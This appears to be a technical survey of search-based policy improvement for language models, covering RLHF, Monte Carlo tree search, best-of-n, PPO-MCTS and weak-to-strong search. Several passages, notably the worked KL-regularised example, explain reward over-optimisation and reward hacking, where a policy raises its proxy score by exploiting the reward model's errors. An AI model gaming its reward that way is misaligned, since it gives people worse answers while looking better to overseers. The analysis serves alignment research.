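# Search-based policy improvement for language model alignment, and reward over-optimisation

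## How search improves a language model's answers, and what it needs to score them

Search-based policy improvement is a family of methods for getting better answers out of a language model. A search program draws many candidate answers, or many continuations of an unfinished answer, scores them, and keeps the ones that score best. A developer can run the search each time a user sends a question and leave the model's weights unchanged, or can train the model on the search results so that it later gives such answers directly, which is called distillation. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, are interested in search because the usual first method, training a model to copy example answers, is limited by the quality of the examples. Search can find answers better than the examples, but it selects whatever scores well, and for most of what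 people want from a language model, the only available score is a learned approximation.

### Writing text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama 3). A sampling program picks one and appends it, and the process repeats until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its choices, describes this as a decision process. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the parts match. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete, when the answer receives a single score. The policy, the rule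 that gives each action a probability, is the language model itself. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a probability for the whole answer, so the model is also a policy over finished answers.

When a search looks ahead in text, the next state is just the current text with a token added, whereas a chess program needs the rules of chess to know which position follows a move. But the rules of chess also determine who won, and text has no equivalent rules for judging an answer. Text also has too many branches for a search to try every token, so most searches work in larger units. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some systems that search over reasoning steps and others that search over entire solutions. Larger units make the tree smaller but the feedback less precise.

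Two quantities appear in all of these methods. The value of a state, V(s), is the average final reward if the policy continues writing from s. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average final reward if the next action is a and the policy continues from there.

### What imitation leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability it gives to each of their tokens. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, shows that when examples are plentiful, SFT moves the model as close as it can get to the teacher's whole distribution of answers, as measured by KL divergence. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average, over answers drawn from the first, of the log of the first's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and is measured in nats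 when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose the people writing examples give an adequate answer 70% of the time and a better one 30% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly will do the same, because its training objective depends only on how common each answer is. Sampling with less randomness makes the better answer even rarer, because the adequate one is more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) makes two related criticisms of imitation. The objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym, and it trains the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. SFT on better demonstrations produces a better model, but somebody has to be able to write those demonstrations.

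People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write the better one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. A group of 40 contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team applied reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model in small steps towards answers that scored well.

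A reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that gives one number, r. Training fits that number to human choices through the formula

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% of people, or of repeated judgements, should favour A.

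InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the supervised baseline, and labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In the earlier summarisation work, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of the gap between their larger models to this. They also lacked the budget to test supervised training on an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. The experiments therefore show that optimising a preference score beats imitating ordinary examples, but not how it compares with imitating excellent ones.

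### Policy improvement, with exact and with approximate values

RLHF is one instance of policy improvement. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook definition of a policy improvement operator, which turns a policy into another whose value is at least as high in every state and strictly higher in some state, unless the first policy was already optimal. The common method is to estimate Q for each action available in a state and move probability towards the actions with higher Q.

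With exact Q values, the recipe cannot lower the expected reward. Suppose that in every state, the new policy's choices have an average Q of at least V, the old policy's value there. Then letting the new policy choose the next token and the old policy choose the rest does not lower the expected reward. The same argument applies at each later token, so we can switch to the new policy one token at a time, without lowering the expected reward, until it writes the entire answer.

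The argument fails at its first step when the values are estimates rather than exact. Suppose two continuations have true values of 0.6 and 0.5, and a network estimates them at 0.55 and 0.70. Moving probability to the second raises the policy's estimated value but lowers its true value. Searching over more candidates makes this problem worse, because the top-ranked candidate is more likely to be there because its value was overestimated.

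Random error is manageable because a search can let noisier estimates move the policy less. Oren and colleagues derive an operator that does this by multiplying each estimated advantage (Q minus V) by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error and τ² is the spread they expect among true advantages. The derivation assumes that errors average to zero. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers breaks this assumption, and averaging does not remove its error. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) note in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a paper on running tree search in parallel, that one cannot assume neural-network evaluations are unbiased or independent of one another, and that an improvement measured by the search's approximate values does not by itself guarantee an improvement in true value.

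### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the best-known way to make such an improvement by looking ahead. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) describe the standard version, which they used for the board game Hex. The program grows a tree of possible continuations from the current state by repeating four stages thousands of times.

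The first is selection. Starting at the root, the program walks down the tree and at each node takes the branch with the highest value of

UCT(s, a) = r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c · √(log n(s) / n(s, a)).

Here n(s) is the number of visits to the node, n(s, a) is the number of visits to the branch, and r(s, a) is the total reward from the branch's visits. The first term is the branch's average result so far. The second is large for branches the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. In the expansion stage, the walk reaches a continuation that is not yet in the tree, and the program adds it as a new node. In the evaluation stage, the program either plays on to the end to get a result (a rollout) or takes an estimate from a value network. In the backup stage, it adds the result or estimate to the statistics of every node and branch on the path to the root. When the budget runs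 out, the program plays the most visited move. For a language model, the root is the prompt, each node is a partial answer, and a rollout means letting the model finish writing.

The share of visits that each move received is a policy for the root state, normally a better one than the policy that guided the search, and a network can learn to reproduce it. In the Hex experiments, a network trained to imitate plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move won 87 of 162 games against it without any look-ahead. The team then added a bonus to the search for moves to which the network gave high probability, and this combination beat plain MCTS in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in plain MCTS gave a win rate of only 56%.

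AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, repeats this exchange from a random start. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, the network takes a position and gives move probabilities p and a value v, its estimate of the final result. MCTS uses both and returns improved move probabilities π from its visit counts. The program plays itself with π, and at the end the rules give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win. Training then lowers the loss

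(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a penalty on large weights, which moves the value towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards those the search found. The next games use the updated network. In chess AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the finished version did not lose any of 100 games to it while searching about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes AlphaZero and the Hex system together as approximate policy iteration, with a search that improves the policy several moves deep in place of the usual single step.

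Training on the result z helps correct errors in this loop. The value network may misjudge a position, but the rules give every finished game an exact score, and each round of training moves the network's estimates back towards those scores. There are no such rules for scoring medical advice or the refusal of a dangerous request. Several groups have since trained language models on the results of the models' own searches, and how well this works depends a good deal on what they use in place of z.

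### Best-of-n, and the signals a search can use

Best-of-n, the simplest search method, uses no tree. It draws n complete answers from the policy, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. It can find a good answer only if the policy sometimes produces one, a property called coverage. If each draw has probability q of being good, the probability that at least one of n independent draws is good is 1 − (1 − q)^n. This is 63% when q = 0.01 and n = 100, but it stays at zero when q = 0, however large n is.

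The choice of score matters as much as the number of draws. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n with their reward models and with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human-judged quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

Best-of-n needs scores only for finished answers, and a reward model supplies them. Its scores for partial answers mean little, because it was trained on complete ones. A tree search also has to compare unfinished answers. A value model is a network that makes this possible by predicting, from the text so far, the reward that the finished answer will get. RLHF with PPO already trains a value model, because PPO compares each reward with a prediction. In the summarisation work, the value model started as a copy of the reward model. Because a value model learns to predict the reward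 model's scores, it picks up the reward model's errors and adds its own. Its estimates also apply only to a particular policy, because a strong model may finish well from an opening that a weak model could not.

A process reward model (PRM) scores the separate steps of a piece of reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each reasoning step by hand, as the first large example. A PRM judges whether a step is sound, while a value model predicts whether the answer will turn out well, so the two can disagree when a correct step leads to a dead end. In practice the distinction is less clear, because many teams reduce human annotation by having a model finish the solution from a given step many times and labelling the step by how often the model succeeds. This measures value more than soundness. One comparison in the survey found that these labels are often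 worse than human ones.

The last kind of signal is a verifier, any procedure that judges whether an answer is right. The verifiers closest to AlphaZero's z compare a number with the known solution of a mathematics problem or run a program against a test suite, though a test suite catches only the mistakes it tests for. A second language model can judge any text, but such judges tend to favour long answers and are sensitive to the order of the candidates. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a reliable check of the final answer exists. They report gains of 10 to 40% in mathematics and program synthesis over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

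Where no such check exists, developers optimise a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality they want. The gold reward is that quality itself, or the best available measure of it. The two can differ on specific kinds of edit. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

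### The KL-regularised optimum

Maximising a reward with no other constraint has a peculiar result even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or on the few that tie for first place, and all variety disappears. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy, the model as it stood before optimisation. The objective for a given prompt is

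average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy),

where beta (β) sets the price of moving away. In the summarisation work the penalty had a further purpose: it kept the policy near the sort of answer that the reward model had met in training, where its scores deserved some trust.

This objective has an exact solution. Fan derives it by writing both terms as sums over all possible answers y, adding a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and setting the derivative for each answer to zero:

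r(y) − β · (log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1) − λ = 0.

Here p₀(y) is the answer's reference probability and p(y) its new one. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). A large β leaves the reference policy almost as it was, and a small one lets the reward take over. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, so coverage limits this method too. The formula is the same whether r comes from a preference model or from a verifier, although PPO and similar algorithms only approximate it.

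Korbak and colleagues treat the formula as a target distribution that one can approximate in two ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights until its own distribution resembles the target, while decoding methods leave the weights unchanged and filter or reweight the model's samples. An error in r distorts the target, so it affects both methods.

For example, suppose a question has three possible answers. The first is typical, with reference probability 0.69 and a true reward of 1. The second is better but less common, with probability 0.30 and a true reward of 2. The third is worthless, with probability 0.01 and a true reward of 0, but it has a feature that the reward model overrates. The proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 3, which match the true rewards for the first two answers but are far too high for the third.

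At β = 1 the three weights are 0.69 × e¹ = 1.876, 0.30 × e² = 2.217 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.201. Dividing each weight by their sum, 4.293, gives the second row of the table. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

| β | Typical answer | Better answer | Worthless answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.690 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0 |
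| 1 | 0.437 | 0.516 | 0.047 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.642 | 0.158 | 1.96 | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.636 | 2.62 | 0.71 | 2.64 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the typical answer to the better one, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. The worthless answer is too rare at first to do much damage, but its odds against the better answer rise as β falls. These odds are (0.01/0.30) · exp(1/β), or about 1 to 11 at β = 1, 1 to 4 at β = 0.5, and nearly 2 to 1 in its favour at β = 0.25. The mean true reward peaks at about 1.51, near β = 0.63. Below that value of β, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimisation. The policy increasingly earns its score through the reward model's mistake, which is called reward hacking.

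The reversal depends on the proxy's error as well as on optimisation pressure. When the formula uses the true rewards instead, the mean true reward rises across the same three values of β, from 1.54 to 1.76 to 1.96. Best-of-n sampling with the flawed proxy produces the same reversal without reinforcement learning. It raises the mean true reward to 1.79 at n = 8, but the mean falls to 1.05 by n = 64, because nearly half of all batches of that size contain the worthless answer and the proxy scores it highest whenever it appears.

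Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges in 2020, and later experiments measured the curves in detail. A developer who watches only the proxy score can't tell when the answers start getting worse, because the proxy score improves in every row of the table.

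## Tree search with the value model left over from reinforcement learning

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a value model alongside the language model. Most developers discard the value model after training and deploy the policy alone. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide MCTS as the trained policy wrote its answers. Their work on this method, PPO-MCTS, was the first direct test of whether search improves a language model already aligned by reinforcement learning. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, had already guided MCTS with a value network, but they trained that network after the translation model was finished.

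### PPO and its value model

PPO applies the KL penalty to each token separately. The penalty for token a is

β · log(p(a|s) / p₀(a|s)),

where p(a|s) is the token's probability under the policy in training and p₀(a|s) its probability under the reference policy. Over a whole answer, the penalties add up to β times the log of the answer's new probability divided by its reference probability, and that log averages out to the KL divergence.

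Because of these penalties, the value model predicts the return, which is the future reward minus the future penalties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as an additional copy of the language model that makes one prediction per token. Some teams start the value model from the reward model instead, as in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction V(s) and the return G that the answer went on to earn.

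The policy learns from the same difference. If the value model predicted 0.4 and the answer earned 1.0, the token chosen at that point gets an estimated advantage A of 0.6, and PPO makes it more likely. For each token, the algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Once a good token's ratio passes 1 + ε, raising it further earns nothing, which keeps each update small.

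### How PPO-MCTS chooses a token

For every token it writes, PPO-MCTS grows a tree from the text so far by running S simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree and at each node takes the token with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)).

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the current node, s′ is the node that token a leads to, and c is a constant, which was 8 in the main sentiment experiments. The factor p(a|s) directs the exploration towards tokens that the policy already favours. On reaching an unexplored node, the program adds the k most likely next tokens as its children and asks the value model for V(s). It plays no rollouts. It then works back up the path to the root with three updates:

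Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · V̄(s′)

V̄(s) ← Σ N(s′) · Q(s, a) / Σ N(s′)

N(s) ← N(s) + 1

Until the answer ends, the token's reward r(s, a) is only the negative of its penalty. γ is a discount factor, and V̄ is the average over a node's children, weighted by visits. After the simulations, the program draws the next token with probability proportional to N(s′)^(1/τ). When the temperature τ is near zero, it takes the most visited token.

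Liu and colleagues start the Q of every new branch at its parent's V, which treats an untried token as average until the search has visited it. Standard MCTS starts Q at 0, which is reasonable in a board game where results lie between −1 and 1, but the returns in PPO can be in the tens. Suppose untried branches start at 0 and the first token tried has a Q of 20. After 50 visits, an untried token with probability 0.1 has an exploration bonus of 8 × 0.1 × √50, or about 5.7, so the search never tries it and keeps following its first choice. Starting Q at 0 instead of the parent's V reduced success at writing positive text from 86.72% to 78.75%, and the proportion of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.79 to 0.36. Raising c restored the variety, but success never exceeded 79.66%.

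### Results on four tasks

In the sentiment task, the model had to continue a negative opening in a positive tone, or the reverse, in at most 20 tokens. In the toxicity task, it had to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts without becoming offensive. In the knowledge task, it had to write a statement of background knowledge that a second model used to answer a commonsense question. In the fourth task, the model was a chatbot trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies.

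| Task | Model | Simulations per token | Measure | PPO alone | PPO-MCTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2 large | 50 | Success rate | 52.44% | 86.72% |
| Negative sentiment | GPT-2 large | 50 | Success rate | 65.28% | 91.09% |
| Toxicity | GPT-2 large | 20 | Highest toxicity in 25 samples, averaged over prompts | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Commonsense knowledge | T5-large | 10 | Question-answering accuracy | 58.69% | 59.11% |
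| Chatbot | LLaMA-7B | 20 | Mean reward | 1.718 | 1.753 |

These automatic measures come directly or almost directly from the rewards that PPO trained on, so the human ratings matter more. Crowdworkers comparing pairs of continuations found the searched text more positive in 49% of cases and the plain PPO text more positive in 27%. When the target was negative sentiment, they found the searched text more negative by 47% to 29%, and in the toxicity test they found it less toxic by 27% to 19%. However, they found plain PPO's text more relevant to the prompt for both positive and negative targets (44% to 37% and 50% to 30%), and more fluent when the target was negative. The sentiment reward did not measure relevance, and the search appears to have reduced it.

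The search improved results only slightly on the knowledge task. Accuracy was 3.62 points higher with statements from plain PPO than with no statements, and 4.04 points higher with statements from the search. Liu and colleagues report this 0.42-point difference as a 12% increase in usefulness. On the chatbot task, reward rose by about 0.036, and the win rate with human judges was 5 points higher than plain PPO's.

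### Why the chatbot gained so little

The chatbot is the task closest to how people use language models, but Liu and colleagues do not explain why its gain was small. The chatbot search ran 20 simulations per token instead of 50. It also used the policy's probabilities unchanged, while the sentiment search flattened them with a temperature of 2 to encourage exploration. In a sentiment test with only 10 simulations, flattening alone raised success from 67.25% to 84.22%, so the settings may explain some of the difference in gains.

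The chatbot's search also lacked the KL penalty. Its PPO training had rescaled rewards batch by batch, and the search could not recover the scale, so it compared tokens by V̄ alone. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty increases the risk of reward hacking. The replies were also longer, up to 256 tokens, so each token had less effect on the outcome and the value model had to predict further ahead.

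The most likely reason, though, is that helpfulness is harder to predict from half an answer than sentiment is. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, provide evidence for this, because they used one method and one small model, PaLM 2-XXS, with different rewards. They trained a separate value model for a frozen language model and tried it in two ways. The token-wise version gives each next token a probability proportional to

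p₀(a|s) · exp(λ · V(s′)),

which applies the formula for the KL-regularised optimum one token at a time, with λ in the place of 1/β. The block-wise version draws K continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats.

When the reward was the length of the reply, block-wise guidance with 6 candidates did as well as best-of-n with 50. With a learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise guidance offered little improvement over the baselines. Block-wise guidance helped substantially but did not match best-of-n. It did match best-of-n when the team used the same value model to guide a larger PaLM 2 model. The value models lost some of the information in the reward model they were trained on. On pairs of finished replies, they agreed with the human preference about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

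### What the ablations show

Liu and colleagues tested whether the search needs a value model by replacing it with the reward model. The success rate for positive sentiment fell from 86.72% to 81.00%, and the text became less fluent. On the chatbot, the mean reward was 1.700, lower than the 1.718 of plain PPO without search. A sentiment classifier can often judge the first ten words of a twenty-word text, but a helpfulness model trained on complete replies scores partial replies unreliably, and the search then uses those scores.

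A second variant kept the value model and removed the tree. It took the policy's most likely tokens, scored each with the value model, and sampled according to those scores. Sentiment success was 62.47%, with poor fluency, and the chatbot's reward dropped to 0.895, about half that of plain PPO. These results do not prove that looking ahead is necessary, because the variant also ignored the policy's probabilities when sampling among those tokens. Mudgal and colleagues keep those probabilities in their token-wise formula.

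The tree search's lead over best-of-n depends on which model selects the best sample. In the main results, the value model selected from 50 finished continuations, and best-of-n had a positive-sentiment success rate of 51.47%, about 35 points below the tree search and slightly below the 52.44% of a single unselected sample. PPO never trains the value model to match the reward of a finished text, and its selections were evidently no better than random. When the reward model made the selection, as it does in ordinary best-of-n, the success rate was 72.16%, about 15 points below the tree search.

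Even that comparison is uneven, because best-of-n then had access to the reward model and the value-guided tree search did not. The fairest comparison gives both methods the reward model. In that setting, the tree search scores 81.00% and best-of-n 72.16%, though the tree search's text is somewhat less fluent. Liu and colleagues report no best-of-n results for the chatbot.

Training the policy for longer is an alternative to search. The original sentiment policy had only 100 steps of PPO. With four times more steps, plain sampling succeeded 75.50% of the time, well below the search. With nine times more, it succeeded 86.34% of the time, practically the same as the search, but its perplexity rose to 4.12, against 3.42 for PPO-MCTS. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Longer training therefore matched the search's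 success rate with somewhat less fluent text, but it doesn't increase the computation needed to generate each answer. Combining both methods, by running search on the policy with four times more steps, raised the success rate to 96.16%.

### The cost of searching at every token

Each simulation calls the policy once and the value model once, so a naive implementation with S simulations per token makes 2S model calls per token. At S = 50, a 20-token continuation takes 2,000 calls, compared with 20 for ordinary sampling. At S = 20, a full-length chatbot reply of 256 tokens takes about 10,000 calls instead of 256. The program can save some of this work by reusing the part of the tree below the token it has just chosen.

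Best-of-n with 50 draws takes about half as much computation as a search with 50 simulations, and it is easier to speed up. A computer can write all 50 answers at the same time, whereas each simulation in a tree search depends on the visit counts from earlier ones. Tree search would also make a user wait for the search to finish before seeing each word.

### Value-guided decoding since 2023

PPO-MCTS was tested on small models that were old or lightly trained. GPT-2 large dates from 2019, and the LLaMA-7B chatbot had 50 steps of PPO. Search has a lot of room to improve a policy that fails half the time, so these gains may not carry over to stronger models.

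Later work also raised doubts about the leftover value model itself. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with PPO and measured the true value of each reasoning step by finishing the solution from there 256 times. It then sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the value network scored the best one highest. For most of training, the network identified the best step little more often than chance. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure of fit, explaining 70 to 90% of the variance in returns. A network could achieve this largely by recognising which problems are hard, but that doesn't help a search choose between two ways of continuing the same problem.

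Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found the same weakness in newer models. The value network correctly predicted whether the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in a solution 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. In one solution, the model's real chance of success fell by 99 percentage points when it wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only answer, but the network predicted a slight rise. Their redesigned network markedly improved PPO training, but in a controlled comparison it still predicted the direction correctly only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for the standard design.

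Many recent models have no value network to reuse. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that GRPO and RLOO, two simpler alternatives to PPO, train without one and instead compare each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Anyone who wants to guide such a model's search with a value model has to train one separately.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a value model to guide search through long mathematical reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million solutions and used it to choose between blocks of 4,096 tokens. Smaller blocks, down to 16 tokens, gave worse results. Because the value model runs only at the end of each block, it adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate the text. With a budget of 256 generations from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning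 model, majority voting scored 39.7% on four mathematics competitions. Weighting the votes by the value model's scores raised this to 43.2%, and adding the block-by-block search raised it to 45.7%, so more than half of the gain came from scoring finished solutions. The search helped only when a weighted vote chose the final answer, and gave no benefit when the program returned the highest-valued solution. With a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the lead over majority voting shrank to 1.4 points, probably because the value model had been trained on the smaller model's solutions.

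Choosing any one token well gains less than the sentiment results suggest. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at points in mathematical solutions where a small reasoning model was especially uncertain about its next token. They continued the solution 128 times from each plausible candidate. The success rates of the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, but part of that gap is due to chance, since an estimate from 128 attempts has a standard error of up to 4.4 points. Still, a linear predictor based on the model's internal activations could partly distinguish better tokens from worse ones, and using it to choose tokens improved the final answers.

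Token-level guidance has done better in safety, where a single bad token can matter more. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) used a small value network trained to predict whether a reply would end up safe. The method rejects a token only if its predicted value falls below a threshold, and otherwise leaves the model's choice alone. On three datasets, this filter raised the proportion of harmless replies from 76–86% to about 93%, while the exponential weighting of Mudgal and colleagues, run with the same value network, reached 80–91%. The filter was also less affected by random noise added to the value estimates, because an error matters only if it moves a token's value across the threshold. But the same language model judged the replies and labelled the value network's training data, so the tests would not reveal mistakes that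 the judge and the value network share.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands. A second, stronger language model chose between whole actions for the agent. This improved accuracy on long terminal tasks by 5 to 10%, but it took so much computation that the researchers called the work more of a thought experiment than a practical method.

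## Tree search guided by small models or by the model's own judgement

Liu and colleagues could guide their search with a value model because they already had one from PPO training. Training a value model from scratch can be as hard as fine-tuning the language model itself, so several groups have tried to guide search with models a developer already has. Some use a pair of small language models, one tuned on preferences and the other its untuned version. Others prompt the language model to evaluate its own partial output.

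### The reward implicit in a pair of models

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum turns a reward into a tuned model's probabilities. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β · log Z.

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Apart from the constant β, this leaves the tuned model's log-probability for the text minus the untuned model's. This difference is the implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO, trains a language model through the same formula. It adjusts the model until σ, applied to the difference in β-scaled implicit reward between two answers, predicts which one people preferred. Anyone who downloads a DPO model and its starting model therefore also gets a reward model.

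The implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, so it can also be computed for an unfinished answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues show in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that this partial sum tracks the value of the text so far.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is "Loved" or "Hated", the second is "it" or "parts", and the untuned model gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25. The reward is 2 for "Loved it", 1 for "Loved parts" and 0 for either answer that starts with "Hated". With β = 1, the formula gives these results:

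| Text so far | Untuned probability | Tuned probability | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loved | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.51 |
| Hated | 0.500 | 0.165 | −1.11 |
| Loved it | 0.250 | 0.610 | 0.89 |
| Loved parts | 0.250 | 0.225 | −0.11 |
| Hated it, or Hated parts | 0.250 | 0.083 | −1.11 |

Each finished answer scores exactly 1.11 (log Z) below its true reward, so the differences between the scores are correct. After one token, "Loved" leads "Hated" by 1.62. The tuned model would follow "Loved" with "it" 73% of the time, which gives an average reward of 1.73. Subtracting the second token's KL penalty of 0.11 leaves a value of 1.62. The same calculation for "Hated" gives 0, so the lead equals the difference in value between the two openings.

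This is exact only if the tuned model is optimal for the reward, and real training only approximates that optimum. The value also assumes that the tuned model will write the rest of the answer, but in weak-to-strong search a different and usually much larger model writes it.

### Steering a large model with a small pair

The method Zhou and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024 keeps W unfinished answers. The large model extends each with K alternative chunks of L tokens, the pair of small models scores all the results, and the program keeps the W with the highest implicit reward. This repeats until the answers are complete. The large model only has to supply text, so it can have a different vocabulary from the small models, or be available only through a commercial interface that hides its probabilities.

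In the first experiments, the guide for each task was a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each. The team had tuned one model in each pair with DPO to write either positive film reviews or good summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives average scores from a separate reward model. Best-of-16 and the search use the same guide and generate the same amount of text.

| Large model | Task | One sample | Best of 16 | Search with W = 4, K = 4 |
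| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Positive reviews | 1.77 | 3.57 | 4.52 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Summaries | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | Positive reviews | 1.92 | 3.16 | 4.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | Summaries | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.01 |

The best way to use 16 samples depended on the task. For GPT-2 XL's summaries, keeping only the best opening at each step gave −0.20, while keeping eight gave 1.01. For positive reviews, keeping one opening was about as good as any other choice, probably because tone is easier to predict from an opening.

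A harder test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. With the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr pair as guide, the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The tuned Zephyr model won only 13.2% by itself. Best-of-4 with the same guide achieved much of this gain, reaching 36.6% and 19.6%. The search's lead over best-of-n is small for any one model, but it appeared with all five large models and both pairs of guides tested.

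The contrast between tuned and untuned models seems essential. When Zhou and colleagues ran beam search on the large models' own probabilities, without a guide, win rates hardly changed. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained half a point and Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost one point.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, replaced the beam search with MCTS. In the first stage, the program grows a tree of chunks written by the large model. It walks down the tree by choosing the node s with the highest value of

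R(s) + c · P(s) · √N(parent) / (1 + N(s)) · (1 + w · H(s)).

P(s) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the large model gave to the chunk's tokens, N counts visits, and c and w are constants. H(s) is the entropy of the large model's predictions, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely. The last factor makes the search explore more where the large model is uncertain. R(s) starts as the implicit reward of the text up to s, and the program raises it whenever it finds a better continuation below s. PPO-MCTS averages over continuations instead, but using the best one is reasonable for a program that will return only one answer.

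The second stage handles finished answers. The implicit reward measures a value for unfinished text but a reward for finished text, so the tree search excludes finished answers from further selection. When the search budget runs out, the program collects the finished answers from the most promising branches and returns the one with the highest implicit reward.

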